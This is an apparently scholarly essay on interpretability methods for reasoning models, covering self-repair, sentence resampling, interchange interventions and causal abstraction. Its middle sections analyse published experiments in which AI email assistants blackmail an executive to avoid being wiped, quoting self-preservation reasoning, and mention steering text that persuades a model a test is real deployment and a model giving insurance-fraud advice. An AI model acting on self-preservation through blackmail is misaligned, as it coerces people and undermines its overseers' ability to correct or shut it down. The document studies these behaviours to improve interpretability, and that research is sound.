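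### A network trained to repair its own state

Recovery is easier to study when the designers build it into the algorithm. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to calculate every value in a network of equations modulo 23. For example, given $x_7 = 20$, $x_{42} = 2$ and $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, the model should find $x_{23} = 22$. The model applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and each pass should solve equations one level further from the given numbers.

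Two features of the design protect the calculation. After each pass, the model rounds its state to discrete symbols, such as a variable's name and its value, and turns these back into vectors for the next pass. A small disturbance that doesn't change any symbol therefore disappears completely. Rounding can't remove a wrong value that is itself a valid symbol, so Altabaa and colleagues also replaced some values at random during training. The training loss covers all values that should be known by pass $t$, including those from earlier passes:

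$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i:\,\mathrm{depth}(x_i)\le t}\ell\big(W_{\text{value}}E_i^{(t)},\,\mathrm{value}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $E_i^{(t)}$ is the state for variable $x_i$ after pass $t$, $W_{\text{value}}$ reads a value from that state, and the loss $\ell$ penalises wrong values. To keep the loss low, the model has to repair a corrupted value in the next pass.

The trained model did this and solved almost all problems with up to 128 variables, even though it was trained on problems with at most 32. The repair training helped only when the block had four layers, not two. The team suggests the model needs the extra depth to fix old errors before it takes the next step.

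In the example, suppose a corruption changes $x_7$ from 20 to 5. A block that recalculated each value from the current state could restore $x_7$ to 20, but in the same pass it would calculate $x_{23}$ as 5 + 2 = 7. To get both right, it must repair $x_7$ first and then calculate $x_{23}$ from the repaired value. In a two-layer model without repair training, the team found that a single calculation already uses both layers, so two calculations in a row would need about four layers.

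Training on the actual disturbance may matter. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction, without steering it during training. The fine-tuned model restarted more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. The two systems are too different for a direct comparison. McKenzie and colleagues suggest training under active steering as a next step.

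If an experimenter ran an interchange intervention on the repairing network, swapping in a value of $x_7$ from another problem, the network would probably restore 20 in the next pass, as it does after any other corruption. The swap would fail even though the network stores $x_7$ at that position, so an explanation has to include the repair to predict the result. Swapping the given number along with $x_7$ should let the new value survive, because the two would then agree. Altabaa and colleagues analyzed in detail only the version without repair training, so it's still unclear whether the repairing version detects errors or recalculates every value on each pass.

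## Does resampling the model's own text give cleaner evidence?

Patches and inserted sentences can both put a model in a state it would not have reached by itself. Experimenters can avoid this by letting the model write the alternative. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, generate many new continuations, and compare the outcomes with those of runs that keep the sentence. This method compares whole distributions of outcomes, so it doesn't need the shared sampling noise that helps when comparing single runs.

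### Cutting the reasoning and generating it again

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used ten hard maths questions that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25–75% of the time. For each question, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging about 144 sentences, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

In one example, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20, but the leading bit is zero, so the right answer is 19. The share of continuations that reach 19 falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence would miss the effect of sentence 13, because the conversion takes many more sentences.

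Resampling also distinguishes sentences that influence the answer from those that are only associated with it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

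Let $A_{S_i}$ be the outcome of runs that keep sentence $S_i$, and $A'_{S_i}$ the outcome of runs regenerated from just before it, with $T_i$ as the new sentence at that position. The counterfactual importance of $S_i$ is

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\big]$$

The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ leaves out runs in which the model writes nearly the same sentence again. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below the dataset median. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten of the new sentences differ from the original.

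They also measured how a sentence changes the probability of particular later sentences, which shows what makes a model check its work. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, the sentence where the model calculated a difference of 89 made several later checking sentences 16 to 28 percentage points more likely. The next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", raised the probability of most of those checks by about 25 points or more.

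### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence once may not remove its content. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from interventions on single steps, and attributes them to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the other steps. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience:

1. They cut the reasoning at the sentence and generate the rest again.
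2. They look for the new sentence most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above the threshold, they add one to the score, cut at that new sentence and repeat.
4. They stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

They then define counterfactual++ importance, which uses only runs where the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i: T_j\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\big]$$

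To see how much the condition matters, suppose a model writes a sentence planning to blackmail someone, and 80 of 100 runs that keep the sentence end in blackmail. The experimenter then generates 100 new runs from just before that sentence.

| What the new run does | Runs | End in blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a similar plan at once | 60 | 48 |
| Writes something else, but the plan returns later | 30 | 24 |
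| Never writes the plan | 10 | 1 |

Across all 100 new runs, the blackmail rate is 73%, and its KL divergence from the original 80% is only 0.014. Counterfactual importance uses the last two rows, where the rate is 62.5%, and gives a divergence of 0.081. Counterfactual++ importance uses only the last row, where the rate is 10%, and gives a divergence of 1.15.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that a KL divergence has no direction. In the example, a rise from 80% to 94% would score about the same as the fall to 62.5%. With several possible outcomes, shifts among irrelevant answers can also inflate the score. They prefer the advantage, a signed measure from reinforcement learning:

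$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the probability of a chosen outcome when the model $\pi$ continues from the text $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of that outcome after the model has also written step $a$. The planning sentence has an advantage of 80 − 73 = 7 points. In one geometry problem, a sentence that questioned the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. An earlier sentence that suspected an error in the problem setup made no difference, although the two sentences read similarly.

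### What keeping only some runs does to the result

Macar and colleagues applied their measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive will have it wiped at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. They took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was negligible, at about 0.001–0.003. Planning sentences scored higher on both measures. The team concludes that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations, and that plans and the recognition of leverage drive the decision.

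Counterfactual++ importance has a weakness here because it selects rollouts by whether an idea returns, which is decided after the intervention. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn social scientists in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that selecting data by something the treatment could have affected distorts the estimated effect.

Suppose the planning sentence has no effect, so 80 of 100 runs end in blackmail with or without it. Runs that end in blackmail usually mention the plan later, and only 8 of the 80 never do. Of the other 20 runs, 18 never mention it. The experimenter keeps only the 26 runs that never mention the plan, and 8 of them, or 31%, end in blackmail. Compared with 80%, this gives the sentence a counterfactual++ importance of 0.57, even though it has no effect.

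Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the exact size of such a gap. If $A$ is 1 when the outcome occurs and $C$ is 1 when the experimenter keeps the run, then

$$P(A=1\mid C=1)-P(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.26 = −0.128. Dividing by 0.26 gives −0.49, which is the fall from 80% to 31%. Pan and Pan studied a different filter, the practice of testing a model's reasoning only on questions it answered correctly. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, this made GLM-5.3 look 7.4 percentage points more faithful to its reasoning than it was across all tasks. They recommend using every run whenever the outcome can be measured for all of them.

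The finding about plans is the most vulnerable to this problem. A model that blackmails someone will usually write down the plan first, so removing every run that mentions the plan removes most of the blackmail. The high score is therefore evidence that models rarely blackmail without planning to, but it is weak evidence about whether the original sentence mattered where it appeared.

The finding about self-preservation is more reliable because those sentences were the easiest to eliminate, which leaves less room for selection. Selection would probably also have raised their score, since a model that never mentions survival may be less inclined to blackmail. Inserting such sentences also had almost no effect, and that test involves no filtering on later events. The scores are strangely low, though. Even with only two possible outcomes, two sets of 100 runs from the same distribution would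 differ by about 0.01 on average by chance. Either the team pooled many runs, or most comparisons had nearly the same outcome every time, in which case few sentences could have mattered.

Macar and colleagues present repeated resampling as a way to remove noise from error correction, and do not discuss selection. But their resilience procedure comes close to solving the selection problem. If the experimenter replaces each returning sentence as soon as it appears, continues from there and keeps every run, the experiment measures the effect of forbidding the idea. In the example with no effect, the blackmail rate would stay at 80%. The published procedure instead cuts at the closest match, which may not be the first match, and its score leaves out runs that still contain the idea.

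### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

The second half of the method adds content. Macar and colleagues call a text change on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They tried to deter blackmail, and whistleblowing in a similar scenario, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other runs. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many candidates from the model at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning.

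The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed or blew the whistle. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100% for some targets. The team first used the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each run. This favours resampling, because resampling is known to change the outcome there, but they found a similar pattern at random positions.

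A separate rating covered only the 128 characters on either side of the insertion. The table also includes results for problems from the MATH dataset. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but continued as before.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changes | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changes | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changes |
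|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, yet hardly moved the final outcome. The models may have returned to their original plan later, as Macar and colleagues suggest with their claim that off-policy text triggers error correction. But the new plan is not always better, and in one published example a handwritten "is this really the right approach?" moved the model from thinking about Kyle's passcode to exploiting his affair. The rating of plan changes also needs a baseline, because a model's plan may change within 128 characters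 without any insertion.

In maths, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect, and handwritten ones were the least likely. But resampled sentences had the highest average effect on a separate 0-to-5 scale, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. This matters for tests like the running total, which are more like the maths problems than the blackmail scenario.

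### Is it the source of the sentence or its content?

The text determines a transformer's internal states, so typing a sentence has exactly the same effect as sampling one with the same tokens. If resampled sentences work better, it must be because they differ from the typed ones.

Resampled sentences may affect the model differently from handwritten ones because they are more familiar to it, or because they contain more than the intended meaning. In one example, the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," identifies a specific weak point. The handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," follows a plain fact from an email, which leaves little to doubt. Both sentences express doubt, but only the resampled one gives the model a reason to drop the idea.

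Researchers who study how texts affect readers face the same problem. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which tends to occur with positive emotion, so comparing optimistic texts with others measures the effect of both. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) calls this combined effect the natural effect. The isolated effect is what remains when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups. Estimating it requires a good description of the rest of the text, because anything the description leaves out can bias the result. Choosing resampled sentences by meaning gives something closer to the natural effect of doubt.

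*Thought Branches* tested sentences the same model had written in other runs. These had little effect, so matching the model's style is not enough. The team also had an AI agent construct sentences using the model's token probabilities, and these still worked less well than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability. The results fit at least as well with the other explanation, that resampled sentences work better because they address the idea just before them. A sentence can be probable without doing that. A better test would hold the objection constant by writing "that's speculative" in several unfamiliar styles after the same speculation, then compare these versions with natural but unspecific expressions of doubt.

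### When direct edits steer better

Other researchers have found that off-policy edits can steer models better than resampling. They worked with DeepSeek R1 and two other models in five settings, including the blackmail scenario, and compared three methods:

- inserting a fixed steering text at random points, about once per tenth of the reasoning
- replacing certain phrases, such as "I should refuse", with the opposite
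- regenerating the text when such a phrase appeared, up to ten times, until it was gone

Random insertion worked best in most settings, and replacement was competitive in one. Regeneration was ineffective in all five. The researchers suggest that a model already heading towards a behaviour expresses it in other words when its text is regenerated. The same problem led Macar and colleagues to measure resilience.

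The two results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. *Thought Branches* selected resampled sentences that expressed a new thought, while the steering comparison only removed phrases. Its inserted text was also blunter and could appear many times in one run. In one case, the replacement text meant to make the model treat a test as real use included "this is clearly deployment, not evaluation". In another, a model asked for advice on insurance fraud reasoned past the first edit and refused, but complied after a second.

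So off-policy text does not always have a weak effect, but a strong effect is not necessarily clean evidence. An instruction repeated throughout the reasoning may change the outcome because the model follows instructions, and this is little evidence of how the model would have decided without it.

### Moving biased reasoning to a clean prompt

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to trace the effect of a hint. They gave an R1-distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions with or without a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. On 40 questions, the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose a run that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that run's reasoning, and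 sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

This resembles an interchange intervention in which the swapped part is text. The model recomputes all its cached states from a prompt without the hint, so any remaining influence of the hint must come through the swapped text.

The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted text grew longer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems to bias many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. Across all their runs, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

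The gradual rise is partly a result of the design, since the team selected runs that ended in the hinted answer. In any run that ends in B, B should become more likely as the reasoning goes on, with or without a hint. A useful control would be to truncate unhinted runs that happened to end in the same wrong answer. If their curves rose in the same way, the shape would reflect how the model reaches a wrong answer in general. This selection does not affect the drop in "Wait", which covers the full set of runs.

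### Steps the model always takes

Resampling can only compare things the model sometimes does. Lin and colleagues state this as the overlap assumption, $0<P(a(X)=1\mid a^c(X))<1$, where $a(X)$ indicates whether the tested feature is present and $a^c(X)$ is the rest of the text. The feature must have some chance of being present and some chance of being absent, whatever the rest of the text is.

Intermediate results in a calculation often violate this assumption. After adding 5, 4 and 3, a competent model almost always writes 12. Macar and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If 12 alone has more than that, this setting will never produce 13 or 20. Resampling then can't measure the importance of the written total, even if every later step depends on it.

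Du and colleagues make the same point about a logical expression that a model can always evaluate correctly. A step that works out part of the expression may be logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have evaluated the expression correctly anyway. They don't consider this a flaw, since the advantage measures what a step adds to the model's chance of success. But it is a serious limit for an interchange test, which is meant to show what would happen if the value were different.

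The experimenter can still type in 13, but this brings back the problems of off-policy edits, including that the model often recovers from inserted errors. A compromise is to use longer lists or larger numbers, where the model makes mistakes on its own. If it then adds the next number to its own wrong total, that supports the running-total explanation without an inserted error. However, the lists that cause mistakes may be unusual, so the result might not apply to easier ones.

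Resampling also doesn't intervene on the model's internal variables. In the blackmail scenario, the emails about the planned wipe stay in the prompt, so a model could act on them without mentioning survival. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are black-box and don't settle whether the models are trying to preserve themselves. But they argue that text and internal processes often correspond, especially in problems too complex for a single forward pass.

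Bogdan and colleagues compared the two levels by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for later sentences changed. The rank correlation with the resampling results was positive for 19 of 20 solutions but averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking attention leaves out. Blocking attention also pushes the model off its normal distribution, as they point out, so the low correlation can't show which method is more accurate.

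## What does a passed or failed interchange test show about an explanation?

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) usually counts as support for an explanation, and a low one as evidence against it. In a long rollout, neither inference is safe. Take the claim that step 4 of the running-total task reads the total from the state at step 3 and adds the next number. With the list 5, 4, 3, 6, 2 and a swapped-in total of 20, it predicts 26 and then 28. Even if the claim is true of undisturbed runs, the test can fail in four ways:

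- Drift: the model uses the 20, but later steps go wrong in the unfamiliar state or text that follows.
- Self-repair: other components cancel the change within the same forward pass, and the model still writes 12.
- Recomputation: step 4 adds up the list again and writes 18.
- Self-correction: the model writes 26 and then returns to 20.

Recomputation makes a failed test misleading only if the swap caused it. If the model adds up the list at every step anyway, as the small counting transformers did with their tokens, the claim is false and the test should fail.

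A false explanation can also pass the test. The patch may activate a pathway that natural runs never use, or the method for locating the variable may be so flexible that it finds a match in almost any network.

### How flexible maps confirm false explanations

In its original version, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable by rotating the network's state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

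- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, because the states differ, the map can distinguish the inputs they came from. It can then send every swapped combination to some state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map works like a lookup table, so the match gives no evidence of how the network computes.

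The team also trained such maps, using small invertible networks. One task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. Rotations tracked the model's ability more closely, although they too sometimes scored above its accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover the results on random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

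In practice, the maps didn't fit everything. On the shape-matching task, an algorithm that copies the first input scored near 50% with every kind of map, which the team attributes to the maps' limited capacity. IIA on the name task was also low when the test sentences used names absent from training. A map that has only memorised the training cases should fail such a test, so a running-total experiment should use new numbers and new list lengths for its final score.

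A linear map can still produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only two directions in the network's state. The state along one direction differs between two kinds of input, and changing the state along the other changes the output. The model may never connect the two, but a map can merge them into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate then makes the input feature appear to control the output. The "illusions" that Makelov and colleagues described are a special case, in which one direction has no effect on the output and the other is normally dormant. In a parasite feature, the model may use both directions, but for unrelated purposes.

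They first tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Swapping the subject's gender with this map strongly shifted Pythia-1B's preference between singular and plural verbs.

Their second case is closer to the running total. Llama-3.1-8B solves 99.1% of two-digit additions, and an interpretability benchmark had proposed that it computes a carry. If so, giving 27 + 64 the carry value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map could. The team gives several reasons to think that this match is false:

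- They moved the state around the map's two coordinates and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other. In a real case of subject–verb agreement, natural prompts already lay in the region that produced their own verb form.
- Deleting both coordinates lowered accuracy only to 98.8%.
- The same carry signal could also change the answer by amounts other than ten.

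The last point is the most convincing, because a method that also confirms a carry with the wrong value is poor evidence for the right one. The deletion result is weaker, because the drop to 98.8% was slightly larger than chance would suggest. Deleting random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13 points. The team acknowledges that other components may also have partly compensated for the deletion. The analysis covers layer 20, so the model might still use a carry in an earlier layer that leaves a trace in layer 20.

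Experimenters can turn the wrong-value result into a control by fitting the same kind of map to a decoy explanation. For the running total, the decoy could predict that a swapped total of 20 leads to 33 at step 4 instead of 26. If the decoy scores as well as the real explanation on new lists, the high score reflects the map's flexibility.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a separate assignment of the network's parts to them.

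### One score, three different models

The following numbers are invented to show how much a single score can hide. Let $u$ be the share of runs in which later steps use the swapped total. Let $c$ be the probability that such a run later corrects itself, and $d$ the probability that it derails if it doesn't. If no run reaches the predicted answer by another route, then

$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{final}} = u\,(1-c)\,(1-d)$$

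Three very different models all have an IIA of 0.6. The table shows what each would write at steps 4 and 5 in 100 patched runs.

| Steps 4 and 5 | Self-correcting model ($u=1$, $c=0.4$, $d=0$) | Derailing model ($u=0.75$, $c=0$, $d=0.2$) | Recomputing model ($u=0.6$, $c=0$, $d=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26, 28 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 26, 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 18, 20 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Any other pair | 0 | 15 | 0 |

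The self-correcting and recomputing models give the same final answers equally often, so final answers can't distinguish them, however many runs are sampled. Reading step 4 reveals the difference within a few runs, because the self-correcting model always writes 26 there, while the recomputing model does so in 60% of runs. The recomputing model has only a 0.6% chance of writing 26 every time in ten runs.

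An experimenter can detect the derailing model even from its final answers by recording the numbers and not just hits and misses, because 15 runs end in neither 28 nor 20. The model's score at step 4 is between 60% and 75%, depending on how many of those runs go wrong at step 4 rather than step 5.

For the self-correcting model, the claim about step 4 is right in every run, so an IIA of 0.6 badly understates its accuracy. For the recomputing model, 0.6 is an accurate score for step 4, but its meaning is still unclear. The model may carry the total on some lists and add again on others, or it may normally carry the total and go back to the list only when it disagrees with the total. Stepwise scores show where a run left the predicted course but not always why, because a low $u$ can also come from repair within the same forward pass or from patching the wrong part of the state.

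The formula also omits false passes. If a share $f$ of the runs that don't use the total still end in 28, the score becomes $u(1-c)(1-d)+(1-u)f$. With $u=0$ and $f=0.6$, a false explanation also scores 0.6. If those runs also produce 26 at step 4, the error won't show up in stepwise scores, and the experimenter has to vary the patch to detect it.

### Should an explanation have to predict the repair?

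If a model carries 20 forward for one step and then corrects it, researchers can reasonably disagree about whether the running-total explanation has failed.

Some would say that an explanation that omits the repair has failed, because repair is part of what the network computes. The same weights produce the repair and the addition, and predicting how the model responds to a changed value requires knowing about both. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) supports this view with a strict formal standard. It defines a strong abstraction as a high-level model in which every possible intervention has a counterpart in the low-level model, and all the results agree. An algorithm without the repair can't meet that standard if swaps trigger repair.

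A researcher could extend the explanation to say that the model carries a total, compares it with the list, and returns to the list's sum if they differ. The extended explanation predicts 26 and then 20. It also predicts that the correction will disappear if the experimenter changes the list so that it adds up to 20 at step 3. This new prediction matters because a researcher could save any explanation by adding "and then the model repairs it" after every failure.

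Others would treat repair and drift as side effects of the experiment. They would argue that the explanation is about undisturbed runs, so the effects of a mechanism that switches on only after a swap shouldn't count against it. This argument is sound for such mechanisms, but it doesn't cover those that already counteract a signal in undisturbed runs. Researchers could also use it to excuse any failed test. Discarding the runs in which the model visibly corrected itself would be worse, because that selects runs by something the patch may have caused.

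A more flexible approach is to test an explanation against a stated set of interventions. Beckers and Halpern include this set in the definition of a causal model. In one of their examples, the low-level model contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone has no proper counterpart in the high-level model, so the formal rules translate it as doing nothing, although it changes both energies. The energy model therefore fails as an abstraction if the low-level model allows this intervention, but works if the low-level model allows only interventions that set all three quantities together.

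Patching one of several copies of the total resembles changing the mass alone. The network's state then corresponds to neither a total of 12 nor a total of 20, so the high-level model has no clear prediction to test.

The set of allowed interventions must not be too small, though. Beckers and Halpern also show that two unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and only one starting condition has a positive probability. An explanation that covers only the few swaps that happened to work would be almost as uninformative. Researchers therefore need to state the set before they see the results.

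Even within a sensible set, few explanations will be exactly right. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far a high-level model is from the system it describes. One of their measures takes into account that the same high-level change can happen in many low-level ways. For example, setting a room to 70°F normally means warming it fairly evenly, so it would be strange to judge a model of room temperature by a case in which one corner is superheated and the rest is frozen, even if the average is 70°F.

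For the running total, many donors can set $S_3$ to the same value $s$. Leaving aside how the two models' outside conditions match up, the measure becomes

$$D=\max_{s}\ \sum_{\mathbf{x}}\Pr(\mathbf{x})\sum_{i}\Pr(i\mid S_3\leftarrow s)\;\delta\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i(\mathbf{x})),\ \mathcal{H}_{S_3\leftarrow s}(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list in the prompt, $i$ is one patch that sets the total to $s$, and $\delta$ measures the difference between the network's result and the prediction. If $\delta$ is 1 for a wrong final answer and 0 for a right one, the sum for each $s$ is 1 − IIA. If $\delta$ is the numerical difference, an answer of 27 is off by 1 and an answer of 20 is off by 8. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of $\delta$ to the researcher, because it depends on what the model is for.

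IIA can depend as much on the distribution of patches as on the network. Suppose that patches succeed 90% of the time when the donor's history is similar to that of the patched run, and 40% of the time otherwise. If nine in ten patches use similar donors, IIA is 85%. If half do, it is 65%. Real scores depend on the choice of donors in the same way. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the related point that the distribution of outside conditions during learning affects how well an abstraction generalises.

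Stating the set of swaps also makes the dispute about repair easier to settle. A claim about how the model normally adds should be tested with swaps that disturb the run as little as possible. If the claim is about how the model handles a wrong total, the swaps should contradict the list, and the claim has to predict the correction.

### A test protocol for the running total

None of the experiments described so far combines all of the checks below. The experimenter should first fix the alignment using separate lists and confirm that a decoy explanation scores much lower. The expected results are inferences from how transformers work and from the earlier experiments.

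| Check | In the running example | Rival reading it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise scores | Probabilities of 26 and 18 at step 4, and of 28 and 20 at step 5 | The model used the total but later corrected it or derailed |
| Sham patch | Donor list 2, 7, 3, with the same total of 12 | Any swap disturbs the run |
| Matched donor | 5, 4, 11 compared with 9, 4, 7, both with a total of 20 | The donor's history clashes with the context |
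| Random donors | Lists with many different totals | The patch forces one fixed answer |
| Graded doses | Donors with totals of 13, 14, 16 and 20 | Repair starts only after a large change |
| All carriers | State, cached values and written total changed together | An untouched copy preserved the old total |
| Sustained patch | 20 at step 3, then 26 at step 4 | A later step undid the change |
| Distance check | Comparison with natural states for a total of 20 | The patch works through an unnatural state |

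Stepwise scores take little compute and make all the other checks more informative. Muratore and Mathis provide a useful way to record them, though they developed it for training patches. They list the candidate answers, then measure the total probability the model gives to the list and how that probability is divided. Suppose that at step 4 the model gives 26 a probability of 0.63 and 18 a probability of 0.27. The candidates have 90% of the probability, split 70 to 30. In a derailing run, the figures might be 0.14 and 0.06. The split is still 70 to 30, but the candidates now have only 20% of the probability, so most of it has gone to answers not on the list.

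It also helps to check whether the model could already give the final answer before the patch. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* did this for models that reason in hidden vectors, by stopping them after each step and decoding an answer. The models solved most of the solvable common-sense questions within the first few steps, but the number of arithmetic problems they solved often kept rising until the last step. If a model can already answer 20 before it writes its third total, the later totals may not determine its answer. But an early answer doesn't prove this, because the model may still use the later steps when it has them.

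A sham patch that copies a run's own state back into itself only tests the software. A sham patch from a donor with the same total but a different list also tests the effect of the swap. With the donor 2, 7, 3, the explanation predicts 18 and 20, as in an undisturbed run. If 15% of sham runs derail and a similar share derail after the real patch, those derailments are no evidence about the total. The sham requires about as many runs as the real test. It also supplies the right total, so it can't reveal a repair triggered by a wrong one.

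If the matched donor leads to 26 and the random donor doesn't, the random donor probably failed because it clashed with the earlier numbers. But matched donors are scarcer for long lists, and success with them supports a narrower claim.

With random donors, the experimenter can plot the number the model writes at step 4 against the donor's total. If the model carries the total, a donor with 15 gives 21 and a donor with 30 gives 36, so the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. If the model recomputes, it writes 18 every time. If the patch forces a fixed answer, the model writes the same number every time, but not 18. Random donors also cause more drift, since most of them conflict with the context.

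Testing changes of different sizes can help explain why an interchange test failed. Suppose the model follows a change in a total from 12 to 13 but returns to its original course after a change from 12 to 20. The explanation may still be right about undisturbed runs, with the model correcting itself only when the mismatch is large. If small changes fail just as often, that defence is much weaker. Small changes need more runs, however, because when the intervention should change an answer from 18 to 19, an ordinary error could also produce 19. For a total, it is safer to take each state from a real donor run than to interpolate between two values, as Ahmad and colleagues did for neurons, because a point halfway between the states for 12 and 20 may not be a state for 16.

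The total may exist at several layers, in the cached keys and values, and in the written text. Patching only one of these can make it look less important than it is. Where Ahmad and colleagues found a core of two neurons, disturbing both changed the later components more than disturbing either one alone. At low doses, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. They attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched neuron still carries when only one is disturbed.

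In the recomputing model from the illustration, $u$ might rise from 0.6 to almost 1 once the experimenter also changes the written total and the cached states. This would suggest that untouched copies caused the earlier failures. But each added carrier makes the test less specific. If the experimenter replaced the whole prompt with a list that adds up to 20, any model that can add would pass. It is therefore better to add carriers one at a time and record which ones change the result. The order can matter, because a copy may have no visible effect until the experimenter has changed the others.

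Suppose a single patch at step 3 produces a total of 26 at step 4, but the model gives 20 at step 5. Setting the total to 26 again at step 4 may prevent this correction. Success would show that step 5 can use a swapped total, but not that the original change at step 3 persisted, because the experimenter supplied the total a second time. Patching 28 into step 5 would be even less informative, because it gives the model the predicted answer. The last patch should therefore come before the step the experimenter scores.

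Repeated patches can also cause the drift they are meant to exclude. If each patch throws 5% of the remaining runs off course, only about 60% are still on course after ten patches, even if the explanation is perfect. A sustained sham, which supplies the correct total at the same steps, provides a baseline for this damage, but an imperfect one, because it doesn't create a growing conflict between the totals and the list.

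The experimenter measures the distance between the patched states and natural ones at the same step and for the same total, using the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. A large distance is a warning, but no threshold separates harmless patches from harmful ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for deciding which divergences matter. They also suggest checking for units that become active only under the patch and repeating the intervention in different contexts, although nobody can test every context.

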